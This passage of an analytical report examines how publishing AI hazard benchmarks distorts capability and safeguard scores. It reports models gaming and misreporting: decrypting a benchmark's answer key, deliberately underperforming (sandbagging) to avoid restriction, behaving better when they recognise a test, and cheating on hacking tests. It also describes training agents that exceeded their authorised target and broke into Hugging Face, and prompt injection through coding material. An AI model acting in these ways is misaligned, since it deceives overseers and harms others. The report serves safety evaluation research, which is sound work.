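The results don't rule out a real benefit. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better on some measures of partial progress. For example, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks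 after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more helpful. It differed from a real attempt to make a weapon because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and let participants complete the tasks separately. They caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A discount based on this trial could therefore be too large for a 2026 model or a more skilled user.

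AI seems to help more when the task is to write a plan. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The two studies are compatible, because carrying out a feasible protocol still requires skills and equipment.

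None of this depends on the questions being public. The VCT questions were not, and even a secret quiz would leave out the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats contamination and the gap between written tests and laboratory work as separate reasons to interpret high scores carefully. It recommends that governance thresholds take test scores into account if those scores can also provide evidence of experimental ability. New questions would remove the contamination problem, but only experiments like this trial can address the gap between written tests and laboratory work.

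### What false alarms cost

The best-documented downside is that safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses, because it chose a wider safety margin for the model's stronger hacking abilities. They trigger on permitted uses less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. This downside comes from the safeguards, and it would count as harm from a false alarm only if the model didn't need them. Nothing in the system card suggests that leaked answers led Anthropic to add them.

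A precaution against one danger can also increase exposure to another. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that the model read while coding, and 56.87% of attempts succeeded before Anthropic turned on its protections against such attacks. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two sets of requests may have differed in other ways, however, and on another test the older model was no easier to attack than Fable 5.1.

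How much a false alarm harms researchers depends on whether the developer can make exceptions. *BioTIER* notes that there is little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access, and that most policies assume access is either public or private. Anthropic's programme for vetted life scientists is one way to reduce the harm. CSIS argues that overly restricting models with hacking abilities would hold back defenders. Its example is Hugging Face, which used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days after the July 2026 break-in. The example shows what defenders can gain from AI, but the claim that false alarms would deprive them of it is only an argument.

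Another drawback is the effort spent on evaluation, and there is good evidence that hazard tests take a lot of money and time. WMDP's questions cost more than $200,000, and the trial by Hong and colleagues occupied a laboratory for eight weeks. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement questions become more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write questions hard enough to separate the best models. Their labour-market data come from micro1, a platform for expert workers, and cover the premium paid for expert judgement. The data do not show how much developers spend replacing hazard tests because they leaked, rather than because models outgrew them.

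The remaining harm, a weaker response to later warnings, is central to the discounting argument but has the least evidence behind it. None of the system cards discussed here records a developer dismissing a real increase in danger because earlier scores had been inflated. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since the developer would presumably call the new score inflated too. Anthropic's biology decisions suggest the opposite, because it kept its protections after the first precautionary step and expanded them for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

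Developers can also respond weakly to a real warning even when no false ones came before it. According to a timeline CSIS cites, OpenAI discovered weeks before the Hugging Face break-in that models in training were coordinating exploits to cheat on impossible tasks. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt the channel they later used in the attack. OpenAI noticed the problem because of an outage, not a test score, and nothing in CSIS's account suggests that earlier false alarms had made the company complacent.

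## Whether models behave differently on tests they recognise

The safe-side argument holds only if publishing a capability test never lowers a model's score. But a model that recognises the test might do worse on purpose. On a safeguard test, a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual, which would inflate a score that is often already too high. In both cases, the test would understate the danger.

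Only some test recognition depends on publication. A model may recognise a particular item from its training data, or a well-known test by name. It may also detect that a situation looks artificial, even if the test is unpublished. Angulo and colleagues don't count test recognition as contamination, because recognising that a question comes from a test gives no information about the answer.

### Recognising a particular test

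Claude Opus 4.6 has identified a public test by name. The test, BrowseComp, is a set of 1,266 problems that a model has to solve by searching the web. In two runs, the model inferred that it might be taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key, according to a summary of Anthropic's account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model had first ruled out another test, GAIA, after checking 122 of its questions.

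Recognition raised the score here, as the safe-side argument would predict, but only slightly. Anthropic found 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways, mostly through ordinary leaks. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Models often remember tests more vaguely than this. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experimental OpenAI model that often claimed to have seen a task before. It might call a scenario "a Redwood task", after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that the model seemed to use the name for almost anything related to AI safety or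 testing. It had presumably picked up the association from published work, and may not have recognised the particular test.

The format of a question can also reveal that it is a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used a language model to search the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, both for remarks that someone seemed to be evaluating it and for remarks that the prompt looked like a test question. The reasoning came from its responses to public tests and to real conversations from the WildChat collection.

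| Source of the prompts | Remarks on being evaluated | Remarks on a test-like question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge quiz) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA (quiz on common falsehoods) | 2.5% | 43.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The high rates for the two quizzes probably reflect their format, which a secret quiz would share. On the lists of harmful requests, Qwen remarked on being evaluated about as often as it did in real conversations. If it had recognised HarmBench and StrongREJECT as famous tests, it would probably have made such remarks more often on them. But the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and some WildChat users were trying to trick a chatbot, so their conversations can look like tests too.

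### How often models notice a test

Models can often tell tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked which was which. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

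These figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question raises the possibility of a test. The real transcripts also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Researchers usually measure unprompted recognition by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that included an early part of o3's training, which was meant to improve its abilities and took place before safety training began. During that part, the share of test runs in which o3 mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The tests check whether a model lies, breaks rules or evades oversight when it has the chance. They differ from capability and safeguard tests, but a good result on them also means less danger.

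The model had not trained on any such tests, so the increase didn't come from practising them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that such remarks stayed at zero on OpenAI's internal engineering tests, which measured ability. But a broader kind of reasoning, about how graders or monitors might judge the model's work, increased on both sets of tests. OpenAI had not published the engineering tests, so publication can't explain the increase on them.

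This broader reasoning seems to be rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, though that sample came from different models.

Newer models don't follow a steady trend:

- Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found remarks about alignment testing in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol.
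- GPT-6 Astra made many more such remarks than Sol, according to the newsletter Transformer, even though it writes out less of its reasoning.
- Anthropic found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

A model that less often mentions being tested does not necessarily notice fewer tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after each interaction, the share of tests the model identified rose from 12.5% with Opus 4.5 to 45.5% with Opus 4.6. The share in which it mentioned, without being asked, that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

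Examining a model's internal activity might reveal that it has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this method found signs of such unstated recognition in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. But such methods are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test.

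Donnelly and colleagues tried to work around this by training a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods to the model's internal activity, but none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models, whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones but hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies did not mention one.

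### Whether recognition improves behaviour

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently on it. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to make the model more or less likely to recognise the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

*WARP*, a paper on AI agents that use a web browser, provides the most direct evidence from a safeguard test. The test measures how often agents follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. When the researchers added a cue saying the task was an evaluation, attacks in DoomArena, an existing test, succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often. A neutral cue of the same length did not have this effect. A developer who relied on a test that agents recognise could therefore overestimate how well the agents resist attacks.

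Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's reasoning instead. Hobbhahn reports that removing remarks about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such remarks from other transcripts decreased it. Both effects were statistically clear but partial. He suggests this is because the model has several competing goals, or because deleting the visible remarks does not remove its recognition that it is being tested.

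To reduce test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 had modest effects, mainly making the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appears in tests. Or it may spot misuse partly by looking for signs of a test, in which case it would do the same with real users and the test results would be accurate. Mowshowitz comments that it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

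Other results suggest that the effect is small. Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic likewise describes the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 as apparently modest, though it considers the trend worth watching. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a simulation might instead behave badly because its actions there have no consequences, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.

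None of these experiments isolates the effect of publication. A cue that a model is being evaluated would presumably work as well on a secret test as on a public one. As with refusal tests, measuring the effect of publication would require closely matched public and unpublished questions. *WARP* includes 50 newly built tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time across six models. But its designers aimed to make them challenging as well as realistic, so a higher success rate than on older tests wouldn't show that the models had recognised the older ones.

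### Deliberate underperformance

Deliberate underperformance on a capability test, often called sandbagging, would do more damage to the safe-side argument. The formula for inflated scores shows how much of it would be needed. With *m* again as the memorised share and *a* as the score on fresh questions, a model that deliberately fails a share *q* of the public questions it could have answered correctly gets a public score of

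S = (1 − q)[a + m(1 − a)],

which is below *a* whenever

q > m(1 − a)/[a + m(1 − a)].

If a model would score 0.60 on fresh questions and has memorised a quarter of the public ones, the public test would understate its ability only if it got more than about 14% of the questions it could answer correctly wrong. For a model that would score 0.95 on fresh questions and has memorised the same share, the threshold is only 1.3%.

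Models can underperform when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI deception, describes an early study in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it answered correctly under other instructions. This shows that a developer or user could hide a model's abilities, but not that a model would do so on its own.

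In another study described there, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. It did worse than without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 also underperformed to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Stating a goal strongly in the instructions made deceptive behaviour in general more likely.

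The best evidence that a model can underperform without being given a goal comes from o3. Apollo and OpenAI gave it a quiz and let it learn that a high score would have an undesirable consequence, such as losing the tested knowledge and not being deployed. Nobody told it to care about this or to answer wrongly. It underperformed in 1.7% of samples at the end of its ability-focused training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that o3 was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

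The model's references to being evaluated increased during the ability-focused training when a high score would block deployment, but did not increase significantly when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

The 10.8% figure can't be used as *q* in the formula, because it is the share of samples in which the model underperformed, not the share of questions it failed. It also comes from a setting built to encourage underperformance, whereas the questions in WMDP or Cybench carry no warning that a good score will lead to restrictions.

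A model might supply that warning itself if it recognised a public hazard test and had learned from its training data that developers restrict models with high scores. In that case, publishing the test would have lowered the score. None of these experiments tests this, because the researchers always stated the consequence or gave the instruction themselves. A model could also learn to hide abilities without recognising any particular test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) suggests that ordinary training might teach a model that revealing dangerous abilities is penalised. That would lower its scores on secret tests too.

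Evaluators can check for one form of underperformance by looking for scores well below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this method from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory problems. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and would get 12 or fewer well under 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to do badly did not show this pattern, so a score near 25 doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to try.

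The safe-side argument is therefore weaker than it would be if models always performed as well as they could. Still, the known examples of models performing below their ability depend on an instruction or a stated incentive, whereas leaked answers have raised scores in ordinary tests.

### How published tests can change behaviour

Papers and news articles describe how researchers test models for misbehaviour and what the models did. When later models are trained on this text, they could learn what a test looks like and behave better only when they recognise one. The training could instead change how they behave everywhere, in which case a changed test result would be accurate.

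Some evidence supports the first possibility. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Deckenbach and colleagues, *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, which suggests that learning about tests during training can make a model's results safer even if the model never mentions being tested. Looking only for such remarks would miss this effect. A description of how the tests work may be enough to cause it, even if no test items leak.

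Training a model on descriptions of other models' behaviour can change its own behaviour too. Donnelly and colleagues generated 164,470 documents about a fictional family of AI models that add a symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B began to do the same. Further training made it stop discussing the symbol in its reasoning. Given no instructions about the fictional models, the final version added the symbol to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU but to none on StrongREJECT.

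The documents contained about 90 million tokens and all described the same habit, so a few published papers would probably have a much weaker effect. That habit, adding a symbol, was also harmless, whereas later safety training might suppress a dangerous one learned this way. Researchers at Anthropic note that less is known about how early training affects a model's preferences than about how it affects knowledge and abilities. They have studied whether training on documents about reward hacking makes the behaviour more likely. A model reward hacks when it earns a high reward by violating the intent of a request.

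If descriptions of misbehaving models did make a new model misbehave, a test that detected this would be measuring a real danger that publication had helped to create. Descriptions of well-behaved models could instead make a new model safer, and its better test result would also be accurate.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement on one safety test is hard to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Astra may have become more reliable, or it may have recognised the kind of situation the test imitates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to consider the absence of failures alongside its findings on test recognition.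 Apollo ran its own tests of Astra's alignment and concluded that, because the model recognised them so often, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

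## Comparing the size and the cost of the two errors

Researchers have measured the largest gaps on safeguard tests, where models comply with harmful requests far more often once someone rewords them. Leaked answers, by comparison, usually add a few points to a capability score, and sometimes much less.

| Test | What the researchers compared | Measured by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Runs that succeeded with answers found online | Hamin and Edelman | At least 0.3% of runs |
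| NYU CTF Bench (hacking) | Public challenges and live competitions | Lee and colleagues | 8.1 points |
| 20 general tests | Scores before and after marking leaked items wrong | *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | 1.3 to 16.6 points |
| Guardrail classifiers | Public prompts and new ones | Young | 6.5 to 57.2 points |
| HarmBench (refusal) | Original requests and reworded ones | *Intent Laundering* | 68.6 points |
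| AdvBench (refusal) | Original requests and reworded ones | *Intent Laundering* | 83.7 points |

The rows are not directly comparable. The Cybench figure is a share of runs, and it counts only the cheating that CAISI's search tool caught. The general tests don't measure hazards. On the safeguard tests, the new prompts were subtler than the public ones, so the gaps reflect harder prompts as well as any effect of exposure.

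Scoring rules differ too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, and counted a reply as a pass only if two language models both gave it a perfect mark. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. The ten models in *Intent Laundering* avoided harmful replies to about 89% of the HarmBench requests they received. The studies used different models and selections of requests, but the 22-point gap shows how much results on the same public test can vary without any new prompts.

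A fairer comparison would use new items that are as hard as the old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on one category of TruthfulQA, a quiz on common falsehoods, and on new questions written to match it. Some models scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher. Inflated TruthfulQA scores make a model look more trustworthy, so they err in the same direction as inflated scores on a refusal test. But the inflation is much closer in size to the capability gaps in the table than to the 83.7 points for AdvBench. Most of the gap on refusal tests may therefore come from subtler prompts and shallow learning, with exposure adding something like 10 or 15 points. That estimate is a rough guess because it relies on a quiz and on models that are now old.

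Some capability tests may also be less reliable than the table suggests. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on BOTS v1, an old public test in which a model investigates security incidents by searching log data, but gave them the questions without the data. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 earned about half. Three other models, including Claude Fable 5, earned only 13% to 18%. The paper calls this spread consistent with contamination but doesn't establish the cause. BOTS v1 tests a defensive skill, but if models had been exposed this unevenly to a hazard test, comparisons between their scores would mean very little.

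Cheating in hacking tests is also more common than the Cybench figure implies. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the UK AI Security Institute's rates, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This cheating includes guesses and attacks on the test's infrastructure as well as online searches, so publication explains only some of it.

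A difference in percentage points can hide how misleading a score is. Someone who wants to misuse a model cares how often it complies. Results on the original AdvBench requests suggest that about one request in 26 would get harmful help, but about seven in eight of the reworded requests did, which is 23 times as often. For comparison, the models that Lee and colleagues tested solved public hacking challenges 2.3 times as often as live ones.

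### How ability changes the size of the error

On a capability test, inflation shrinks as models improve. By the formula m(1 − a), a model that has memorised a quarter of the items gains 10 points if it would score 0.60 on fresh items, but only 1.25 points if it would score 0.95. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* presents a dashboard of biology tests on which the best models' scores are rising on every one. If that continues, leaks will have less room to inflate scores, even as they spread.

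Safeguard tests have no such built-in trend, because here *a* is the share of fresh harmful requests that a model refuses, and a model can become much more capable without refusing more of them. If a model has memorised the same quarter of the test, its score rises by 1.25 points if it would refuse 95% of fresh requests, and by 20 points if it would refuse only 20%.

A leak raises the scores of the worst-performing models most on both capability and safeguard tests. The largest errors therefore matter least on capability tests, where those models are the least able to do harm, and most on safeguard tests, where they are the worst protected.

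Unlearning aimed at a public quiz is an exception to this pattern, because the more knowledge a model has, the more its lowered score understates that knowledge. So a capability test that developers train against is least reliable for the most capable models.

### What each error costs

A large error can still be the cheaper one. Suppose that a share *p* of models are dangerous, that judging a safe model dangerous costs 1 unit, and that judging a dangerous model safe costs *C* units. The average loss per model is

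loss = p × (miss rate) × C + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate).

The table uses invented error rates and assumes that one model in five is dangerous (p = 0.2). On the exposed capability test, leaked answers raise the scores of some borderline dangerous models above the threshold, so misses fall from 10% to 5%, but they also raise the scores of many safe models above it.

| Test | Misses | False alarms | Loss | Loss at C = 50 |
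|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 10% | 5% | 0.02C + 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Exposed capability test | 5% | 25% | 0.01C + 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Exposed safeguard test | 40% | 2% | 0.08C + 0.016 | 4.02 |
| Exposed capability test, high scores discounted | 30% | 2% | 0.06C + 0.016 | 3.02 |

At C = 50, the exposed capability test does better than the clean one, as expected from the safe-side argument. The two losses are equal at C = 16, so the exposed test is better only if a miss is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If readers discount high scores because they know about the leak, this advantage disappears, and the exposed test's loss at C = 50 is nearly three times the clean test's. The exposed safeguard test is worse than the clean one unless a miss is less than 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which is implausible for any serious hazard.

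The break-even point of 16 depends heavily on p, the share of models that are dangerous. With these error rates it is 4(1 − p)/p, which is 4 if half of all models are dangerous and 76 if one in twenty is. An exposed capability test is therefore hard to justify while dangerous models are rare, because nearly every extra alarm is false.

*C* is also hard to estimate. It is an average over all misses, most of which would lead to no disaster. If an attack would be 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and misjudging one model raised the chance of such an attack by one in 2,000, *C* would be 50. Someone who thinks the added chance is one in 10,000 would put *C* at 10 and prefer the clean test. So people who agree about the tests can still disagree about leaks because they disagree about the chance of an attack.

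There is a better objection to leaving a capability test exposed, which is that evaluators can get the same caution by lowering the threshold on a clean test. If every model had memorised the same share *m* of a quiz, then a threshold of *T* on the leaked quiz would pick out the same models as a threshold of

(T − m)/(1 − m)

on fresh items. With T = 0.50 and m = 0.25, that is one third. In practice models memorise different shares, as the BOTS v1 results suggest, so a leak lowers the threshold by a different amount for each model. An evaluator who lowered it deliberately could probably catch as many dangerous models with fewer false alarms. If the clean test then missed 5% and raised false alarms for 15%, its loss at C = 50 would be 0.62, which is less than the exposed test's 0.70.

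A defender of the safe-side argument could reply that a developer in a hurry to release a model won't choose a lower threshold, but a leak imposes one. That is a fair point about incentives, though the developer can still discount the score by blaming the leak.

Raising the pass mark on an exposed safeguard test is much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash would meet any pass mark on AdvBench, but it complied with nearly all of the requests when they were reworded. HELM Safety's other harmful-refusal sets have pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 even under the strict rule, which leaves little room to tell good safeguards from bad ones.

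### Which argument releases now rest on

In early 2025, OpenAI could defend releasing o3 by saying that it fell below every High threshold. OpenAI can no longer use that defence for its strongest models in biology and hacking. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

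OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways to reach that level. A model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A test that uses undiscovered flaws is much less open to inflation than one built from old competition challenges, because the answers can't have leaked.

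Anthropic has made a similar argument about biology and chemistry. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations", an argument that relies on safeguards.

Once a developer has accepted that a model is dangerous without safeguards, an inflated capability score can no longer cause a false alarm at that capability level. The developer still needs to know whether the safeguards work, so the safeguard tests matter more, and publishing those tests makes them miss safeguard failures.

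The invented error rates show how much this matters when a developer runs both kinds of test. A model with a dangerous ability and poor safeguards gets through if the capability test misses the ability, or if the capability test catches it but the safeguard test passes the safeguards.

- With clean tests of both kinds, each missing 10%, the chance of this is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%.
- If only the capability test leaks, the chance falls to 14.5%.
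- If only the safeguard test leaks, the chance rises to 46%.
- If both leak, the chance is 43%.

An exposed capability test adds much less caution than an exposed safeguard test removes. If the developer treats the model as dangerous whatever it scores, the capability test no longer affects the result, and the chance of missing a real danger is 10% with a clean safeguard test and 40% with an exposed one. The calculation assumes the two tests err independently.

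The shift is incomplete, because developers still cite a model's inability as evidence of safety at higher levels of danger. Anthropic says that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research and is not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. It also considers Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to would-be weapon makers without expertise. It makes the same claim about automated research for Sonnet 5 as for Opus 5, partly because Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. If the stronger model had memorised more of a test, however, this comparison would make the weaker one look further behind than it is.

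### Open-weight models and developers who still claim inability

The case for putting safeguard tests first assumes that safeguards stay in place. Retraining an open-weight model can weaken them, as the title of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) indicates. Barnett and Thiergart write that a misuse test is reassuring only if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Once the weights are public, attackers have essentially the same access as the evaluators. The developer of an open-weight model has to show that it cannot do the harmful thing even after retraining, so capability tests matter more than refusal tests.

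Releasing a model's weights also changes the costs. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can respond to a false alarm by adding a classifier that blocks some harmless requests. A developer of an open-weight model may have to withhold it or train a new one. If that makes a false alarm five times as costly and the cost of a miss stays the same, *C* falls from 50 to 10, and the exposed capability test has a higher loss than the clean one (0.30 against 0.24). But a miss may also cost more, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

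An exposed test can also understate danger. A developer could use unlearning to lower an open model's WMDP score and then present the low score as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, although a short round of retraining might bring that knowledge back. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* lists WMDP among refusal benchmarks, which it defines as tests where declining to answer is the only safe response. If WMDP is a refusal benchmark, a low score isn't evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

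Large developers still use public tests in their capability assessments. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) used WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge, and public sets such as ProtocolQA, a 108-question part of LAB-Bench, to measure the ability to correct laboratory procedures. Nova Premier scored 0.84 on WMDP's biology questions and 0.66 on its chemistry questions, 2 and 3 points above Amazon's earlier Nova Pro. A score of 0.84 can't show that a model lacks this knowledge. Two models close to the top of a public quiz may also differ by more than their scores do, so a claim that Nova Premier adds little danger could be wrong if it rests on the small rise over Nova Pro.

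### How much private testing limits both errors

The most consequential recent decisions seem to depend less on public questions than these examples suggest. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, examines Anthropic's finding that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. It notes a reliance on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for that threshold known to MCNAIR is the RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Leaked answers have little effect on an expert's judgement of a long piece of work, though experts can be wrong for other reasons.

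Outside testers also withhold some questions. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, added biology tests in 2025 that it does not publish, according to its *2025 in Review*. SecureBio later reported that it ran four question sets on an unreleased frontier model, which beat every other model it had tested on virology. CAISI mixes public and private tasks in its own version of CVE-Bench.

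Keeping questions private reduces both errors, because a model has fewer answers to copy and a developer has fewer requests to train on, but it doesn't eliminate either one. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and argue that holding a test back prevents only the type in which the items themselves reach the training data. A model can still find an answer during the test, for example, or have already learned an outcome it is supposed to predict. Angulo and colleagues audited documents that report or describe evaluations and found none that addressed all five types.

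Private testing also leaves outsiders exposed to errors that the developer may have avoided, because journalists, customers and smaller governments mostly see public scores.

### A measurement that would separate the explanations

Most of the disagreement about size comes from comparing public items with new items that are harder, easier or different in style. A better design would start with one capability test and one safeguard test, each split at random into two halves. The evaluators would run both halves on current models, publish one half with its answers or prompts, and keep the other secret. They would then run both halves on models trained after publication. The effect of exposure is

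E = (public score − secret score) after publication − (public score − secret score) before publication.

The earlier models' scores show whether the two halves are equally hard, because neither half can have been in those models' training data. Subtracting the gap between their scores on the two halves removes any difference in difficulty left by the random split.

Haimes and colleagues showed that something close to this is possible even after a test is public. They wrote new TruthfulQA questions by hand, so that no language model could bias them, and then tested whether the new set could be told from the old. People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, about what guessing would give. A classifier trained to separate the sets was right 54% of the time, close to chance. Three models released before TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets.

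The method Haimes and colleagues used has a weakness that a planned split would avoid. Models that predate a famous test are usually much weaker than current ones, so they can't reliably show whether two sets are equally hard for a strong model. Haimes and colleagues had to help their old models with worked examples and extra guesses.

The halves would also need to be large. With 1,000 items in each and a score near 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.5 points in either direction. Halves of that size could reveal a gap like the 8-point one between public and live hacking challenges, but not an effect as small as the one CAISI found in its Cybench logs.

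| Result after publication | On the capability test | On the safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Public half scores higher (E above 0) | Leaked answers make models look too dangerous | Developers have fitted the published requests, so models look too safe |
| Public half scores lower (E below 0) | Unlearning or deliberate underperformance hides ability, so the safe-side argument fails | Models handle published requests worse, which would be a surprise |
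| Halves stay equal and both rise | Models have improved, or have practised on similar items | Models refuse more harm, or have learned the style of the test |
| Halves stay equal and neither rises | Publication has had little effect | Publication has had little effect |

If scores on the public and secret halves of a test are equal and both rise, the result is the hardest to interpret, since scores on the secret half can be inflated too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded test items with the same meaning raised scores by 13 to 22 points on other items from the same test that the model had never seen. Some of that gain could be real knowledge on a virology quiz, but on a refusal test it could mean that the model has learned how the test's writers phrase things.

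The safeguard test therefore needs a third set, made by rewording the secret requests without changing their purpose. Angulo and colleagues recommend finalizing such changes before any scoring and reporting the results on both versions. If models trained after publication refuse more of the secret requests but no more of the reworded ones, they have learned the style of the test requests. If they refuse more of both, the safeguards have improved, and publishing half the test may have helped.

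LAB-Bench and AILuminate, which both have hidden items, could supply some of this evidence now. But parts of both are already public, so any results from before publication would have to come from older models. The developers of a new test could run it on the best available models the day before they publish it.
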